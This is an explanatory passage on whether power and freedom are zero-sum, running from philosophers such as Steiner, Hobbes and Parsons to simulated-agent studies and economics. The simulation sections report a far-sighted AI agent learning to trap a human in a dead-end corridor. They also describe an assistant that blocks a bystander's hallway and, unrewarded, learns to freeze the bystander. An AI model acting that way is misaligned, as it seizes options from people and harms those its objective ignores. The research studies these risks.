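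Steiner could reply that neither passenger can be certain of the seat while the other might still take it. His claim would then be about guaranteed options, and two people can't both be guaranteed the same seat. But one person can gain a guarantee without the other losing one, as in the shirt game. This would happen if the driver reserved the seat for one of the passengers.

Ian Carter, whom Schmidt quotes, tests the law with a room divided into ten spaces, each big enough for one person. Someone alone in the room can stand in any of the ten. If two people split the room evenly, each can use five spaces, so each has 5/10 and the total is 1. If they share the room instead, each can use every space except the one the other occupies, so each has 9/10 and the total is 1.8.

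Adding more people to Carter's room shows the limits of sharing. With five people, each can use six of the spaces, and the total is 3. With ten, each can use only the space they are standing in, and the total falls back to 1. The conservation law therefore describes a full room well, but not a room with spare space.

Adding up individual freedoms can also exaggerate what people can do, as adding up the POWER of two chess beginners did. In an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, ten people are in a locked room. Any of them could pick up a heavy key and get out, but the door would then lock permanently with the others inside. As long as none of them tries to leave, each of the ten is free to leave, although only one could do so.

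Kramer's solution is to count combinations of actions too. *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (Garnett 2022) gives the simpler example of someone who is free to go to the park today and free to go to the beach today, but not free to do both because they are too far apart. Similarly, each person in Cohen's room is free to leave, but not without trapping the others. If the door stayed open, each could leave without trapping the others, so the group would have more freedom. According to the University of Cambridge, Kramer's book *The Quality of Freedom* aims to show that a society's total freedom can be measured, which would have little point if the total never changed.

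The total can also go down. Andreas Schmidt imagines one person breaking another's legs. The victim can no longer walk, and because another person caused this, he is not only unable to walk but also unfree to do so by Steiner's definition. It is hard to see what anyone else has become free to do in exchange. Berblinger (2000), in *Das Recht auf gleiche ursprüngliche Freiheit*, a German study of Steiner's theory, also concludes that the conservation claim fails on Steiner's own terms.

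### Power as an advantage over rivals

Hobbes made a similar claim about power in *The Elements of Law*, where he counted only the excess of one man's power over another's. This is right when two people push on opposite sides of a door. If one pushes with a force of 60 kilograms and the other with 50, only the difference of 10 moves the door. If both train until they can push twice as hard, the difference is 20, and the weaker one is further behind. But Hobbes's subtraction is wrong when they push a cart in the same direction, because their strengths add up and the training helps them both.

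His definition also makes the total constant. If one person's excess is 10, the other's is −10, so the two sum to zero however strong both people become.

Scholars of international relations have made similar claims about states. The mercantilists, who shaped economic policy in early modern Europe, thought a country could gain wealth or power only at another's expense. Robert Gilpin, a twentieth-century realist scholar, accepted that two countries can both become richer, but held that "power is always relative" and that one state's gain in power must be another's loss. John Mearsheimer, another realist, writes that each state's overriding goal is to maximise its share of world power.

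Read traces the realists' view to the assumption that a state's power is its capacity to win wars. If power means the probability of winning a war between two countries, and one of them has to win, the probabilities add up to 1, so neither country can gain power unless the other loses it. Read thinks we should neither dismiss nor accept this view of power too quickly. It is more convincing for countries than for neighbours, because countries have no police to call.

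The political scientist David Baldwin objected that power depends on who is trying to get whom to do what, and in what situation. A's power over B can grow at the same time as B's power over A. For example, if two countries connect their electricity grids and come to rely on each other, each can threaten to cut the other off. So the total amount of power-over isn't fixed either.

Peter Morriss, who defends the view that power is an ability, says that power itself is never constant-sum, though he admits that sometimes one person can gain power only if another loses it. Read replies that the harder question is how one person's power-over affects other people's power-to, which Morriss's definition doesn't answer.

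### Power as something people create

According to Read, the sociologist Talcott Parsons developed the most complete alternative. He was answering C. Wright Mills, who had argued that a small elite increasingly held the real power in the United States. Parsons objected that Mills looked only at how people divide power, when they also have to produce it, as they do wealth.

Parsons compared this process to banking. Suppose you deposit $100 and the bank lends $90 of it to a builder. You can still spend your $100, and the builder can spend the $90, so together you have $190 to spend. If the builder uses the loan well, there will also be more to buy. In Parsons's comparison, citizens are like depositors. They commit themselves to obeying laws and supporting policies, trusting that the government will use this support for shared goals. The government can then do things it couldn't do before. His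 main example was the New Deal, in which the US government took on a much larger role in the economy.

Power can also shrink, much as a bank fails if all its depositors want their money at once. Parsons thought that the accusations of the McCarthy era reduced the power of American government by destroying trust in it. He treats a constant total as a special case, in which everyone follows a routine, nobody makes new commitments, and one person's gain is therefore another's loss.

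Read's main criticism is that Parsons never explains who gets the new power. Read compares Parsons to an economist who can report a country's total income but not the income of a typical household. The sociologist Michael Mann used Parsons's theory to describe the first states, around 3000 BC. These states had far more collective power than anything before them, but Mann thinks most of their inhabitants were worse off because they could no longer leave. This doesn't support the claim that the total is fixed, but it does show that a rising total may not benefit the people living under it.

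In Hannah Arendt's account, too, power can appear without anyone losing it, because people create it by acting together. But Read compares power in her sense to a switch that is either on or off, which makes it hard to say whether anyone has gained more of it. He is also unconvinced by her claim that power and violence are opposites. She credited the success of Vietnamese guerrillas against the US military to power, although they used violence very effectively. He does think she explains better than Parsons what individuals gain from collective power, which is the chance to speak and act in their own way in public life.

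Read thinks we can say that power has grown even if not everybody has gained. Requiring everybody to gain would rule out almost any reform, since some people profit from the existing arrangements. But he insists that a theory should let us identify which individuals and groups have gained and which have lost.

### Shares, abilities and rank

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate three things that a person can gain. *Abilities* are what someone can do, which is power-to. A *share* is someone's fraction of a total, and a *rank* is a position in an order. Suppose A and B each have a well, and their only ability is to pump water:

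| What happens | Buckets a day (A, B) | Shares (A, B) | A's excess over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10, 10 | 50%, 50% | 0 |
| Both pumps get twice as good | 20, 20 | 50%, 50% | 0 |
| A's pump gets four times as good, B's twice | 40, 20 | 67%, 33% | 20 |
| Instead, A takes half of B's water | 15, 5 | 75%, 25% | 10 |

The shares always add up to 100%, but the abilities add up to anything from 20 buckets to 60. In the last two rows, A rises from a tie to first place, which necessarily puts B second. Yet the better pumps doubled B's abilities, while the theft halved them. Anyone who measured B's power by Hobbes's excess would have to conclude that the better pumps hurt B more than the theft did.

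Shares and rank still matter when people compete for something that only one of them can have. Suppose a field is auctioned and bids are made in buckets of water. A and B have an equal chance if they have 10 buckets each, but A can always outbid B if A has 40 and B has 20. If B needs the field more than the extra water, B was better off before the pumps improved.

Some people want rank for its own sake. Hobbes wrote of glory, the pleasure of thinking oneself more powerful than a rival, and Read mentions fame and status as goods of the same kind. He adds that even then, both rivals can sometimes get what they want, if each believes they are the better one and nothing forces them to find out who is right.

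A newcomer can lower everyone else's share and rank without taking anything from them. If C arrives with a pump that raises 1,000 buckets a day from a distant lake, the shares of A and B fall from 50% to about 1% each, and they drop to joint second place, but each still has 10 buckets a day. A very capable AI could lower humanity's share of the world's abilities in the same way. It might also reduce what people could do, depending partly on whether it needed the same resources.

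### Resources that compete and resources that don't

Economists call a resource *rival* if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Land is rival because two people can't build different houses on the same spot. Economic growth hardly changes the amount of land, but it can make each hectare more productive, through better seed or taller buildings. It can also make land more expensive, because more people can afford to bid for it.

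Energy is rival too, since two people can't burn the same litre of fuel. But new power stations can increase the supply, so growth can allow everyone to use more. The sunlight that falls on a field is more like land, because the supply is fixed. A solar panel over the field takes light from the crop, and better technology only gets more out of the same light. Some people who worry about AI disagree about whether a very powerful system would leave the Earth its sunlight.

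Votes are a purer case of competition, because only their proportion matters. If a hundred voters each get ten votes instead of one, nobody gains influence, and each new voter reduces everyone else's share. The political theorist Mark Haugaard, whom Read discusses, argues that democratic elections can still increase total power. The losers accept the result because the rules let them compete again and perhaps win. This is a gain in abilities, even though the shares of the vote still add up to 100%. Read notes that the gain disappears if the same side always loses.

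Knowledge and designs are different because people can share them without giving them up. If A gives B a drawing of a better pump, both can use it, and so can the other settlers. Growth adds new designs without using up the old ones. Steiner's premise that actions need physical things is still true, because each settler needs steel to build the pump, but the drawing lets all of them do more with the steel they have.

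People can make knowledge exclusive by keeping it secret or patenting it. Simmonds observes that intellectual property concerns neither objects nor spaces, so it fits poorly with a theory of freedom as the possession of things. A patent on the pump restricts what B may do with B's own steel. Some knowledge, such as a password or the location of buried gold, also loses its value when it spreads.

Better knowledge can even increase the competition for rival resources. A's new pump does B no harm if they draw water from separate sources, but if their wells reach the same groundwater, the pump may lower the water level until B's well runs dry, even though A has no wish to hurt B.

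## Simulated worlds in which one agent's options affect another's

A definition of power isn't enough to determine how often one agent's gain is another's loss. Whether A's new pump dries up B's well, for example, depends on where the water comes from. Researchers can test the question more directly in small simulated worlds, where they can calculate both agents' options in every position and then change a single rule.

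In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) reported the first experiments that measured POWER for two agents at once. One agent stands for a human and the other for a powerful AI. They move around the same board at the same time. In the simplest version, they can share a square, so neither can block the other.

### A human who learns first

The program first finds the human's best policy for each of many randomly drawn goals, with the other piece moving at random. It then freezes these policies, gives the AI its own goals, and finds the AI's best policy against each frozen human policy. Harris and Suo chose this order because they expect a powerful AI to learn so much faster than people that people would seem to stand still to it, much as evolution seems to stand still to us.

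The AI's POWER is defined as usual. The human's POWER is the average amount its frozen policies earn once the AI has arrived, even if a human who understood the AI could earn more.

On the nine-square board, the two pieces can be arranged in 81 ways. If the agents always have the same goal, each has as much POWER as the other in every arrangement. In that case, the human has slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914), because the AI is better at pursuing their shared goal.

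When the agents' goals are unrelated, the human does best in the centre with the AI in a corner. The AI also does best in the centre, but the human's position hardly matters to it. Across the 81 arrangements, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5. It would have been −1 if every gain for one had been an equal loss for the other. Arrangements that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, with many exceptions. Harris and Suo call this *instrumental misalignment by default* because nobody had given the agents opposing goals.

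Harris and Suo then gave both agents the same goal some of the time and unrelated goals the rest of the time. The conflict disappeared, in the sense that the correlation in POWER reached zero, when the agents had the same goal about one time in five, which is a correlation of 0.2 between their goals. Harris and Suo say that another way of mixing goals could give a different figure.

A correlation is also an average over many situations. Harris and Suo give the example of two friends playing the building game Minecraft, who may benefit from each other's options most of the time but still compete for a particular block of gold. The correlation also doesn't show whether the human would be better off without the AI, because every board position it compares includes the AI.

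### The maze and the corridor

The conflict appeared again in a maze of 31 squares with junctions, corridors and dead ends. Harris and Suo first made the agents short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.1, so that each step of delay cut a reward's value to a tenth. In one comparison, the human stayed on the same square while the AI's position changed. The human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in the corridor next to the human, and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction further away, where it had more ways to go.

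Harris and Suo then barred the agents from sharing a square. This reversed the order of the two values, to 0.640 and 0.651, because an AI in the next square now blocked one of the human's moves. The AI also lost POWER when the two were side by side. Both agents therefore had a reason to stay apart, and this small shared interest made the correlation less negative.

For far-sighted agents, with a discount factor of 0.99, the same rule had the opposite effect:

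| Agents | Correlation when they can share a square | Correlation when they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The reason was a dead-end corridor in one corner of the maze. If the human was inside it and the AI was close enough to reach the entrance first, the AI could trap the human there. The far-sighted AI had its highest POWER in these positions, and the human's POWER was much lower there than elsewhere. A short-sighted agent gains little from a trap that takes two moves to set. When Harris and Suo varied the discount factor, the trap's advantage appeared quite suddenly, somewhere above 0.9.

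Even in this small maze, a physical rule can ease a conflict or make it worse, depending on how far ahead the agents plan. This is a reason not to assume that a conflict that looks mild among short-sighted systems will stay mild as they plan further ahead.

### What the unrelated goals were about

The goals are "unrelated" in the sense that you can't infer one agent's goal from the other's. Each agent's rewards still depend heavily on where the other one is, because Harris and Suo drew a separate reward for every arrangement of both pieces. The human might get 0.9 for standing in the centre while the AI is in the top-left corner, and 0.1 for standing there while the AI is in the top-right. Each time the AI moves, the human faces a completely different set of rewards.

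This assumption causes all of the conflict in the version where agents can share squares. If each agent cared only about its own square, the human's POWER would depend only on the human's square, and the AI's only on the AI's. Every human square is paired with every AI square exactly once, so the correlation between the two agents' POWER would be 0.

The corridor result depends less on this assumption, because a trapped agent really does have fewer places to go. But the assumption helps explain why the AI gains so much from the trap. An AI rewarded for particular arrangements of both pieces benefits when the human can't move away, while one rewarded only for its own position would benefit only if the human might otherwise get in its way.

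People sometimes care where others are and what they do, so the assumption isn't absurd. But a stranger taking a step doesn't completely reorder most of what people want.

The human's frozen policy is another limitation. It responds to the AI's current position, but the human learned it while the AI was moving at random, so the human enters the dead end without expecting the AI to guard the entrance. Some of the human's lost POWER may result from this outdated policy, and a better-informed human could avoid that loss. Harris and Suo think their setting is a useful model of a world in which AI learns far faster than humans, but a poor model of the period before that. In early tests, they also found that the results depended considerably on how the AI moved during the human's training.

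They acknowledge that they can generalise little from their results. They ran hundreds of experiments but described only a handful, and they say their conclusions rest on "anecdotal examples". They prove that such conflicts can exist and suspect that misalignment by default is common, though they add that it would be good news if they were wrong.

### An assistant that serves one person

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied people with separate goals. Their grid contains a user, a bystander, an AI assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching their own goal square, and a new goal then appears elsewhere. Neither gains or loses points because of where the other stands. The assistant's objective is to help the user and doesn't include the bystander.

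One everyday example is a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. This makes it harder for the manager's colleagues to meet, even though the assistant isn't trying to hinder them and may not represent them as people at all.

The study measures the harm by comparing two assistants in the same world:

Bystander disempowerment = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

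Here J is the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less. The reference assistant moves at random. Any positive result means the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Yang and colleagues use a variant called *effective empowerment*. It is the information that an agent's actions carry about its later situation when the agent acts in its usual way, without the search for the best way of mixing actions. Suppose a bystander in a corridor steps left, steps right or stays put, each a third of the time. The next position reveals the action exactly, which gives 1.58 bits. If the assistant pushes a box into the square on the right, stepping right has the same result as staying put, and the score falls to 0.92 bits. (Ordinary empowerment would be 1 bit.)

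To estimate this in the grid, the program fixes the bystander's first move, lets everyone move at random for the rest of the three steps, and records where the bystander ends up. The score therefore reflects the boxes and bodies close to the bystander, and a box five squares away doesn't lower it until the bystander comes nearer. The estimate also replaces the assistant's real policy with random moves, so it can't detect an assistant that is ready to block the bystander but hasn't yet done so. It leaves out the exposure to interference that worries Pettit, as POWER does in the example of the unused lock.

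Yang and colleagues also proved a theorem that gives conditions under which the harm occurs. They define a *local tradeoff* as an action that raises the user's future empowerment and lowers the bystander's, compared with what the reference assistant would achieve. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if it chooses such actions more often than the reference assistant does and the resulting losses exceed any gains to the bystander from the trained assistant's other actions. For example, if the extra tradeoffs reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 5 bits over an episode and the other actions increase it by at most 3, the bystander ends up worse off.

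The theorem does little more than add up the bystander's gains and losses. It shows that occasional harm isn't enough to meet its condition, since an assistant might block the bystander once and open three doors later. Whether real assistants choose tradeoffs often enough to meet the condition is a factual question that the theorem doesn't answer.

### Boxes in the hallway

An earlier version of the study described four hand-designed worlds. In one, the user starts trapped behind boxes, and the assistant can push or pull any box next to it. The trained assistant frees the user by pushing a box to the right, which blocks the hallway the bystander needs. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without touching the box. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did, because its objective didn't reward doing so.

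In another world, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It helped the user less than before and harmed the bystander about as much. In a third version, the assistant had no body and could move any box on the grid. The bystander still lost empowerment, even though the assistant couldn't stand in anyone's way. The last assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps at a time. Nobody rewarded it for this, but it did so more often as training went on, presumably because a bystander who can't move is less likely to get in the user's way.

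To test whether the harm depended on the people's goals, the researchers made 110 versions of the push-and-pull world. They moved the goals and the keys that each person had to collect first, but kept the walls, boxes and starting positions the same. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 versions. In the other four, a goal in the hallway prevented the assistant from pushing the box across. The harm required a passage that one box could close, but hardly depended on what the two people wanted.

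These were 110 versions of a single floor plan, chosen because it had such a passage. For the revised study, Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts and trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment without knowing the user's goal, and others to help the user reach a known goal. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and what it could do.

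The width of that range matters more than either end. The rate changed a great deal when the researchers kept the same layouts and changed only the objective, so layout alone can't explain the harm.

Greater ability didn't consistently make the harm to the bystander worse either. A more capable assistant has more ways to obstruct the bystander, but also more ways to help the user without obstructing anyone. If it can pull as well as push, it can free the user and then clear the hallway, whereas an assistant that can only push may jam a box there permanently. An assistant that can move boxes from a distance doesn't have to stand in the hallway. Yang and colleagues conclude that, with the right objective, a more capable assistant could help its user with less unintended harm. As the push-only example shows, taking abilities away is also an unreliable way to protect the bystander, because the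 user may lose more from it than the bystander gains.

The percentages describe the layouts that the program generated, which aren't typical rooms. The program places the user on a square with few open neighbours and surrounds the user with boxes. It places the other boxes away from the bystander's shortest route, and discards the layout if the bystander can't reach a goal. Every assistant therefore has a strong reason to start moving boxes, and the bystander usually starts with a clear route that the moved boxes could block. Nobody knows how often offices or hospital wards resemble these layouts.

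### Compared with what?

Using a random assistant as the reference also affects what counts as harm. A random assistant moves boxes around and will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident. In one case that Yang and colleagues count as disempowerment, a box traps the bystander and the trained assistant leaves the box in place.

The corridor example shows the difference this makes. Suppose that a random assistant leaves the box beside the bystander half the time and somewhere harmless the other half, so that the bystander's average score is 1.25 bits:

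| What the trained assistant does | Score if nobody touches the box | Score with a random assistant | Score with the trained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a box that was already in the way | 0.92 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| Pushes a box into the way | 1.58 | 1.25 | 0.92 |

Compared with the random assistant, the bystander loses 0.33 bits in both cases. Compared with a world where nobody touches the box, the bystander loses nothing in the first case and 0.67 bits in the second. Most people would say that only the second assistant took anything from the bystander.

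The random reference has some merit. An assistant with a body could block a hallway for a whole episode just by standing still. Comparing a trained assistant with an untrained one in the same world isolates what the training added. The definition also works with other references, so a researcher who wanted to separate obstruction from a failure to help could repeat the measurements with an assistant that does nothing. Until someone does, a rate of 96% shouldn't be read as the share of layouts in which the assistant worsened the bystander's position.

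### Counting the bystander

Yang and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used the 106 versions of the push-and-pull world in which the original assistant had done harm. The bystander's empowerment rose in about half and didn't change significantly in the rest. Where it rose, it ended only about 2% above the level with a random assistant, so the new objective mostly prevented a loss.

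Over the 106 layouts, the user reached significantly fewer goals with this assistant than with one that ignored the bystander, and the bystander reached significantly more. In the layout the researchers examined most closely, both people were still better off than with a random assistant. Whether the user's loss is a fault depends on whom the assistant is for. Someone who has paid for a personal assistant may think it is, but colleagues who can't find a meeting room may disagree.

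Adding the scores doesn't fully protect the bystander, since the assistant would still take 1 bit from the bystander to give 2 to the user. Adding them also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do. That is easy on a grid with one bystander, but Yang and colleagues expect it to become difficult in a crowd.

### Agents that seek options for themselves

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, published in April 2026, each agent acts to raise its own empowerment. Neither study above quite tests what happens when an agent sets out to widen its own options. Harris and Suo's AI pursues particular goals, and they calculate its POWER from the results, while Yang and colleagues' assistant acts on someone else's options.

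The simplest of its worlds has two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic cord. Each agent can turn only its own hinge, and its empowerment is its control over its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung upright and stayed there, while the cord held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could stand upright together and had high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent had.

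The researchers then changed one agent's aim to raising its partner's empowerment. The partner could now stand upright even when it was too weak to do so alone, and the stronger the helper was, the weaker the partner could be and still stand. Making one agent stronger reduced or enlarged the other's options, depending on what the stronger agent was trying to do.

In a simulated flock of 125 agents, average empowerment fell when each agent followed the usual rule of turning to match its neighbours, as they all came to head the same way. When every agent sought its own empowerment instead, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and the average stayed much higher. So agents that all seek more options can all keep more of them. But when the members of a flock of 100 worked to empower a single leader, the leader gained empowerment and the others gave up much of their freedom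 to choose a direction.

The method is biased towards conflict because it treats other agents' actions as noise that interferes with an agent's control. It still produced cases in which no agent had to lose.

### Necessity, frequency and cause

The painted rooms showed that one agent's options can grow without shrinking another's. The two upright pendulums show the same for agents that pull on each other, and in some of the layouts an assistant helped the user without harming the bystander. Harris and Suo's negative correlations are consistent with this, because many positions can suit both agents when the correlation is −0.5.

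The frequency of conflict is harder to establish. Harris and Suo didn't sample worlds systematically, so their work gives no estimate of how common conflict is. Yang and colleagues do give rates, but a different rule for placing boxes would change them. The rate would presumably be close to zero in an open field with no boxes, and it might be higher in a building made entirely of narrow hallways.

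The evidence is best on what causes these losses. In both studies, the clearest ones occurred where one agent could close a narrow passage that another needed. Harris and Suo showed that the ability to block can matter more when an agent plans further ahead. Yang and colleagues showed that the objective matters even when the layout stays the same, and that an assistant can harm a bystander whom its objective ignores. Their result is more worrying for ordinary uses of AI, because the harm doesn't require a goal that refers to other people's positions, only a shared bottleneck and an objective that leaves someone out.

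None of these agents can make an offer. The human in the dead end can't pay the AI to move aside, and the bystander can't promise the user anything in return for keeping the hallway clear. In the world with one box and one hallway, a brief conversation might have kept the hallway clear, since the user would have lost nothing by leaving the box alone.

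## How trade can enlarge both agents' options

Two agents that can strike a bargain may both end up with more options, even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose a strong agent can make 10 units of food or 10 tools in a day, or a mixture such as 5 of each, while a weak agent can make 2 units of food or 1 tool. The strong agent can gain from trading with the weak one, even though it can make more of either good, because the two agents give up different amounts of food to make a tool. The strong agent gives up 1 unit of food for each tool, whereas the weak agent gives up 2. The strong agent therefore has a *comparative advantage* in tools, which means that it gives up less of other goods to make them. The weak agent has a comparative advantage in food, because it gives up half a tool for each unit of food, while the strong agent gives up a whole one.

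Any price between 1 and 2 units of food per tool benefits both agents. At a price of 1.5, the weak agent can spend the day making 2 units of food and trade them for 1.33 tools, instead of the 1 tool it could have made alone. The strong agent gives up 1.33 tools for the food. In the time it would need to make that food itself, it can make 2 tools, so trading leaves it with an extra 0.67 of a tool.

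Without trade, the weak agent's option set contains every combination for which

food + 2 × tools ≤ 2

With trade, the condition is

food + 1.5 × tools ≤ 2

The second set contains everything in the first, and more. The strong agent's set grows too. The agent can make 8.67 units of food and 1.33 tools, sell the tools for 2 units of food, and finish the day with 10.67 units.

| | Weak agent alone | Weak agent with trade | Strong agent alone | Strong agent with trade |
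|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most food in a day | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10.67 |
| Most tools in a day | 1 | 1.33 | 10 | 10 |

Neither agent controls the other. Each changes what the other does, so Dahl's measure M would record some influence in both directions, but neither can make the other accept a trade, and each can still do everything it could do alone. However, the weak agent's guaranteed options haven't grown. It can be sure of only 1 tool, and can get the extra third only while the strong agent is willing to trade.

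The price determines how the two agents divide the gain from trade. When the weak agent sells its 2 units of food, they together gain exactly one tool a day at any price in the range. At 1.5 units of food per tool, the weak agent gains a third of a tool and the strong agent gains two thirds. At 1.9, the weak agent gains only 0.05 of a tool and the strong agent gains 0.95. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* likewise argues that AI and human workers may both benefit, but that comparative advantage doesn't settle how they divide the benefit.

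Trade can benefit both agents even when the gap between them is large. If the strong agent became ten times better at both jobs, a price of 1.5 units of food per tool would still leave both better off. But if it improved only at farming, so that it could make 20 units of food or 10 tools, it would give up 2 units of food for each tool it made. The weak agent gives up the same amount, so no price would benefit both. The most tools the weak agent could get would fall from 1.33 back to 1, although nobody had taken anything from it. So an agent's growing abilities can shrink a trading partner's options just by making the partner less useful.

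### More options or a better life

Having more options does not always improve an agent's welfare, meaning how well its life goes. If the weak agent only ever wants food, it will eat 2 units a day with or without trade, so the extra options will make no difference to its welfare.

Welfare can also rise while options shrink. Suppose the strong agent takes over the weak agent's field and workshop, forbids it to work, and sends it 3 units of food and a tool every day. This is more than the weak agent could ever have obtained by trading, but it now has one option instead of many. Someone who judged the arrangement by welfare might approve of it.

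The economist Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, discusses a case where more options might make people worse off by their own standards. When a hypermarket opens in a small German town, each resident might wish he could stay away, because he fears what it will do to his tastes, but be unable to resist the low prices and wide choice. Sugden admits that his theory has little to offer on such problems of self-control.

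Sugden still prefers to judge markets by the options they provide, partly because he thinks people's preferences change too much with the situation to be a reliable measure of welfare. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. You have good reason to want a larger pension even if you don't know whether you will spend it on a world cruise, dementia care, or finding homes for stray dogs. Kreps's rule and POWER also value options before anyone knows how they will be used, but both require a list of possible tastes or goals, which Sugden's approach does not.

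### Opportunities that people have together

Counting each person's options separately is a problem in a market, because one person can buy only if another sells. Sugden therefore asks what groups of people could do by trading with one another. His model covers exchange but not production, so suppose the weak agent has already made 2 units of food and the strong agent 10 tools. These are their *endowments*, what they hold before any trade. Food will serve as money, the good that everyone always wants more of.

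An exchange, q, is a list of what a person gains and gives up. "Gain 1 tool, give up 1.5 units of food" is one example, and making no trade is another. Each person i has an opportunity set, Oᵢ, containing the exchanges that i is free to choose. The definitions use three further terms:

- Exchanges are *feasible* for a group if the group's gains and losses of each good add up to zero.
- They are *allowable* if each person's exchange is in that person's opportunity set.
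- An exchange is *dominated* if the person's opportunity set contains another that leaves them with more money and the same amount of everything else.

The *Opportunity Criterion* first requires the market to clear, which means that the exchanges people actually choose are feasible for everyone together. It then requires that, for every feasible combination of exchanges among all the people in the economy,

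qᵢ ∈ Oᵢ for every person i, or qᵢ is dominated in Oᵢ for at least one person i

If everyone together has enough goods to carry out a set of trades, then either the rules allow those trades or somebody could get the same things more cheaply.

A ban on trade fails this test. The market clears because nobody buys or sells, but the ban prevents the two agents from swapping a tool for 1.5 units of food. Neither agent's side of that swap is dominated, because the only option the ban leaves them is not to trade.

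The *Strong Opportunity Criterion* extends the second requirement to every group S, however small:

If the exchanges of the members of S are feasible for S, then qᵢ ∈ Oᵢ for every i in S, or qᵢ is dominated in Oᵢ for at least one i in S

The difference between the two criteria matters most for a group of one. Under the strong criterion, every agent can refuse all trades and keep its endowment. Suppose the rules make the weak agent hand over half a unit of food, then let both agents trade freely at 1.5. These rules can satisfy the ordinary criterion, because the two agents together miss no useful trade. They fail the strong criterion because they forbid the weak agent from keeping all its food, which it could do on its own.

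Sugden showed that a competitive market satisfies the strong criterion whenever everyone can trade freely at a single set of prices and the market clears. The proof uses the net value of each person's exchange at market prices, which is the value of what they gain minus the value of what they give up. When people in a group trade only among themselves, these net values add up to zero, because whatever one member receives, another gives up. If every net value is zero, each exchange is on market terms, so the market already offers it or something better. Otherwise somebody's net value is negative, and that person could get the same goods from the market and keep more money. For example, if the market price of a tool is 1.5 units of food and the weak agent considers paying 1.8, it can buy the tool at the market price and keep the other 0.3.

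The criterion doesn't require fair distribution, so the theorem is weaker than it may sound. If the hermit owned every well and the settlers had nothing to sell, a market in water could still satisfy the criterion, because the settlers would be free to keep their endowments, even though those endowments would be worth nothing.

The criterion also considers only combinations of options that people could carry out together, since an option in a person's budget may not be available to everyone at once. At 1.5 units of food per tool, the strong agent's 10 tools are worth 15 units of food, but the weak agent has only 2 units to sell. In a real market, shops hold stock, so one customer can usually buy bread instead of rice, but if every customer did so on the same morning, most would go home without bread.

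### How outsiders can lose

Both agents gained in the food-and-tools example, but it included no one else. Suppose a farmer brings 12 sacks of grain to market, and three villagers each spend all 12 of their coins on grain. The price that sells all the grain is 36 / 12 = 3 coins a sack. If a rich newcomer arrives and spends another 36 coins on grain, the price rises to 72 / 12 = 6 coins a sack.

| | Before | After |
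|---|---|---|
| Price of a sack | 3 coins | 6 coins |
| Sacks each villager can buy | 4 | 2 |
| Sacks the newcomer buys | 0 | 6 |
| The farmer's takings | 36 coins | 72 coins |

Each villager can now afford only half as much grain as before, even though nobody has threatened or cheated them and they still have their coins. The market satisfies the Strong Opportunity Criterion both before and after this loss, so the theorem does not rule it out.

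Economists call such a loss a *pecuniary externality*, a cost that reaches third parties through prices. They usually regard it as a matter of distribution, because someone else gains at least as much. Here the villagers would need 36 more coins in total to keep buying 4 sacks each, and the farmer takes 36 more coins than before. Pollution, by contrast, can waste resources as well as shift them between people.

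Endörfer (2021), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, doubts that this difference should matter so much. In one of his examples, Ann lives by selling apples until a company opens a stall beside hers and puts her out of business by selling good pears very cheaply. In another, a drug company dumps waste in a river and damages the livers of people who drink from it. Many liberals think the state may step in to prevent harm to others, yet they would restrain the polluter and leave the pear seller alone. Endörfer argues that the efficiency of markets doesn't justify treating Ann's loss as an exception.

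Ann and the villagers have fewer options whether or not the pear seller has done anything wrong, and an equal gain for the farmer doesn't feed them. But the state could prevent every such loss only by stopping people from changing what they buy and sell. Sugden accepts that people can have a wide range of opportunities only if other people's choices can expand or shrink each person's range, and he concludes that markets cannot be fair.

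Computer memory is a current example on a much larger scale, in which companies that build AI systems are the newcomer. According to *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026), chipmakers have switched production to the advanced memory that AI systems use. At one Hong Kong computer shop, 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory used to cost HK$300 to HK$400 and now costs HK$1,500. A Chinese industry source quoted in *AI capacity crunch drives up consumer tech costs, deepening China's deflation* (Shu, 2026) attributed higher phone prices to this shift in production rather than to stronger demand for phones.

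The effect on buyers is large. Global smartphone shipments fell by a record 22% in the third quarter of 2026, which IDC attributes to the cost of memory (*Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026). IDC expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, up 16.5%, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. Nobody took a phone away from anyone. The shortage may ease as chipmakers expand, but Samsung's finance chief expects memory to stay scarce through 2028. Some of the people who can't afford a new phone may also benefit from the AI systems that use the memory, though phone prices don't show whether they do.

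Individuals can lose even when people as a whole have more opportunities to trade. Sugden imagines two neighbouring economies with a barrier between them and different prices on each side. When the barrier comes down and a single set of prices emerges, groups of people can make trades they couldn't make before. But anyone who used to buy something on the side where it was cheaper may now have to pay more.

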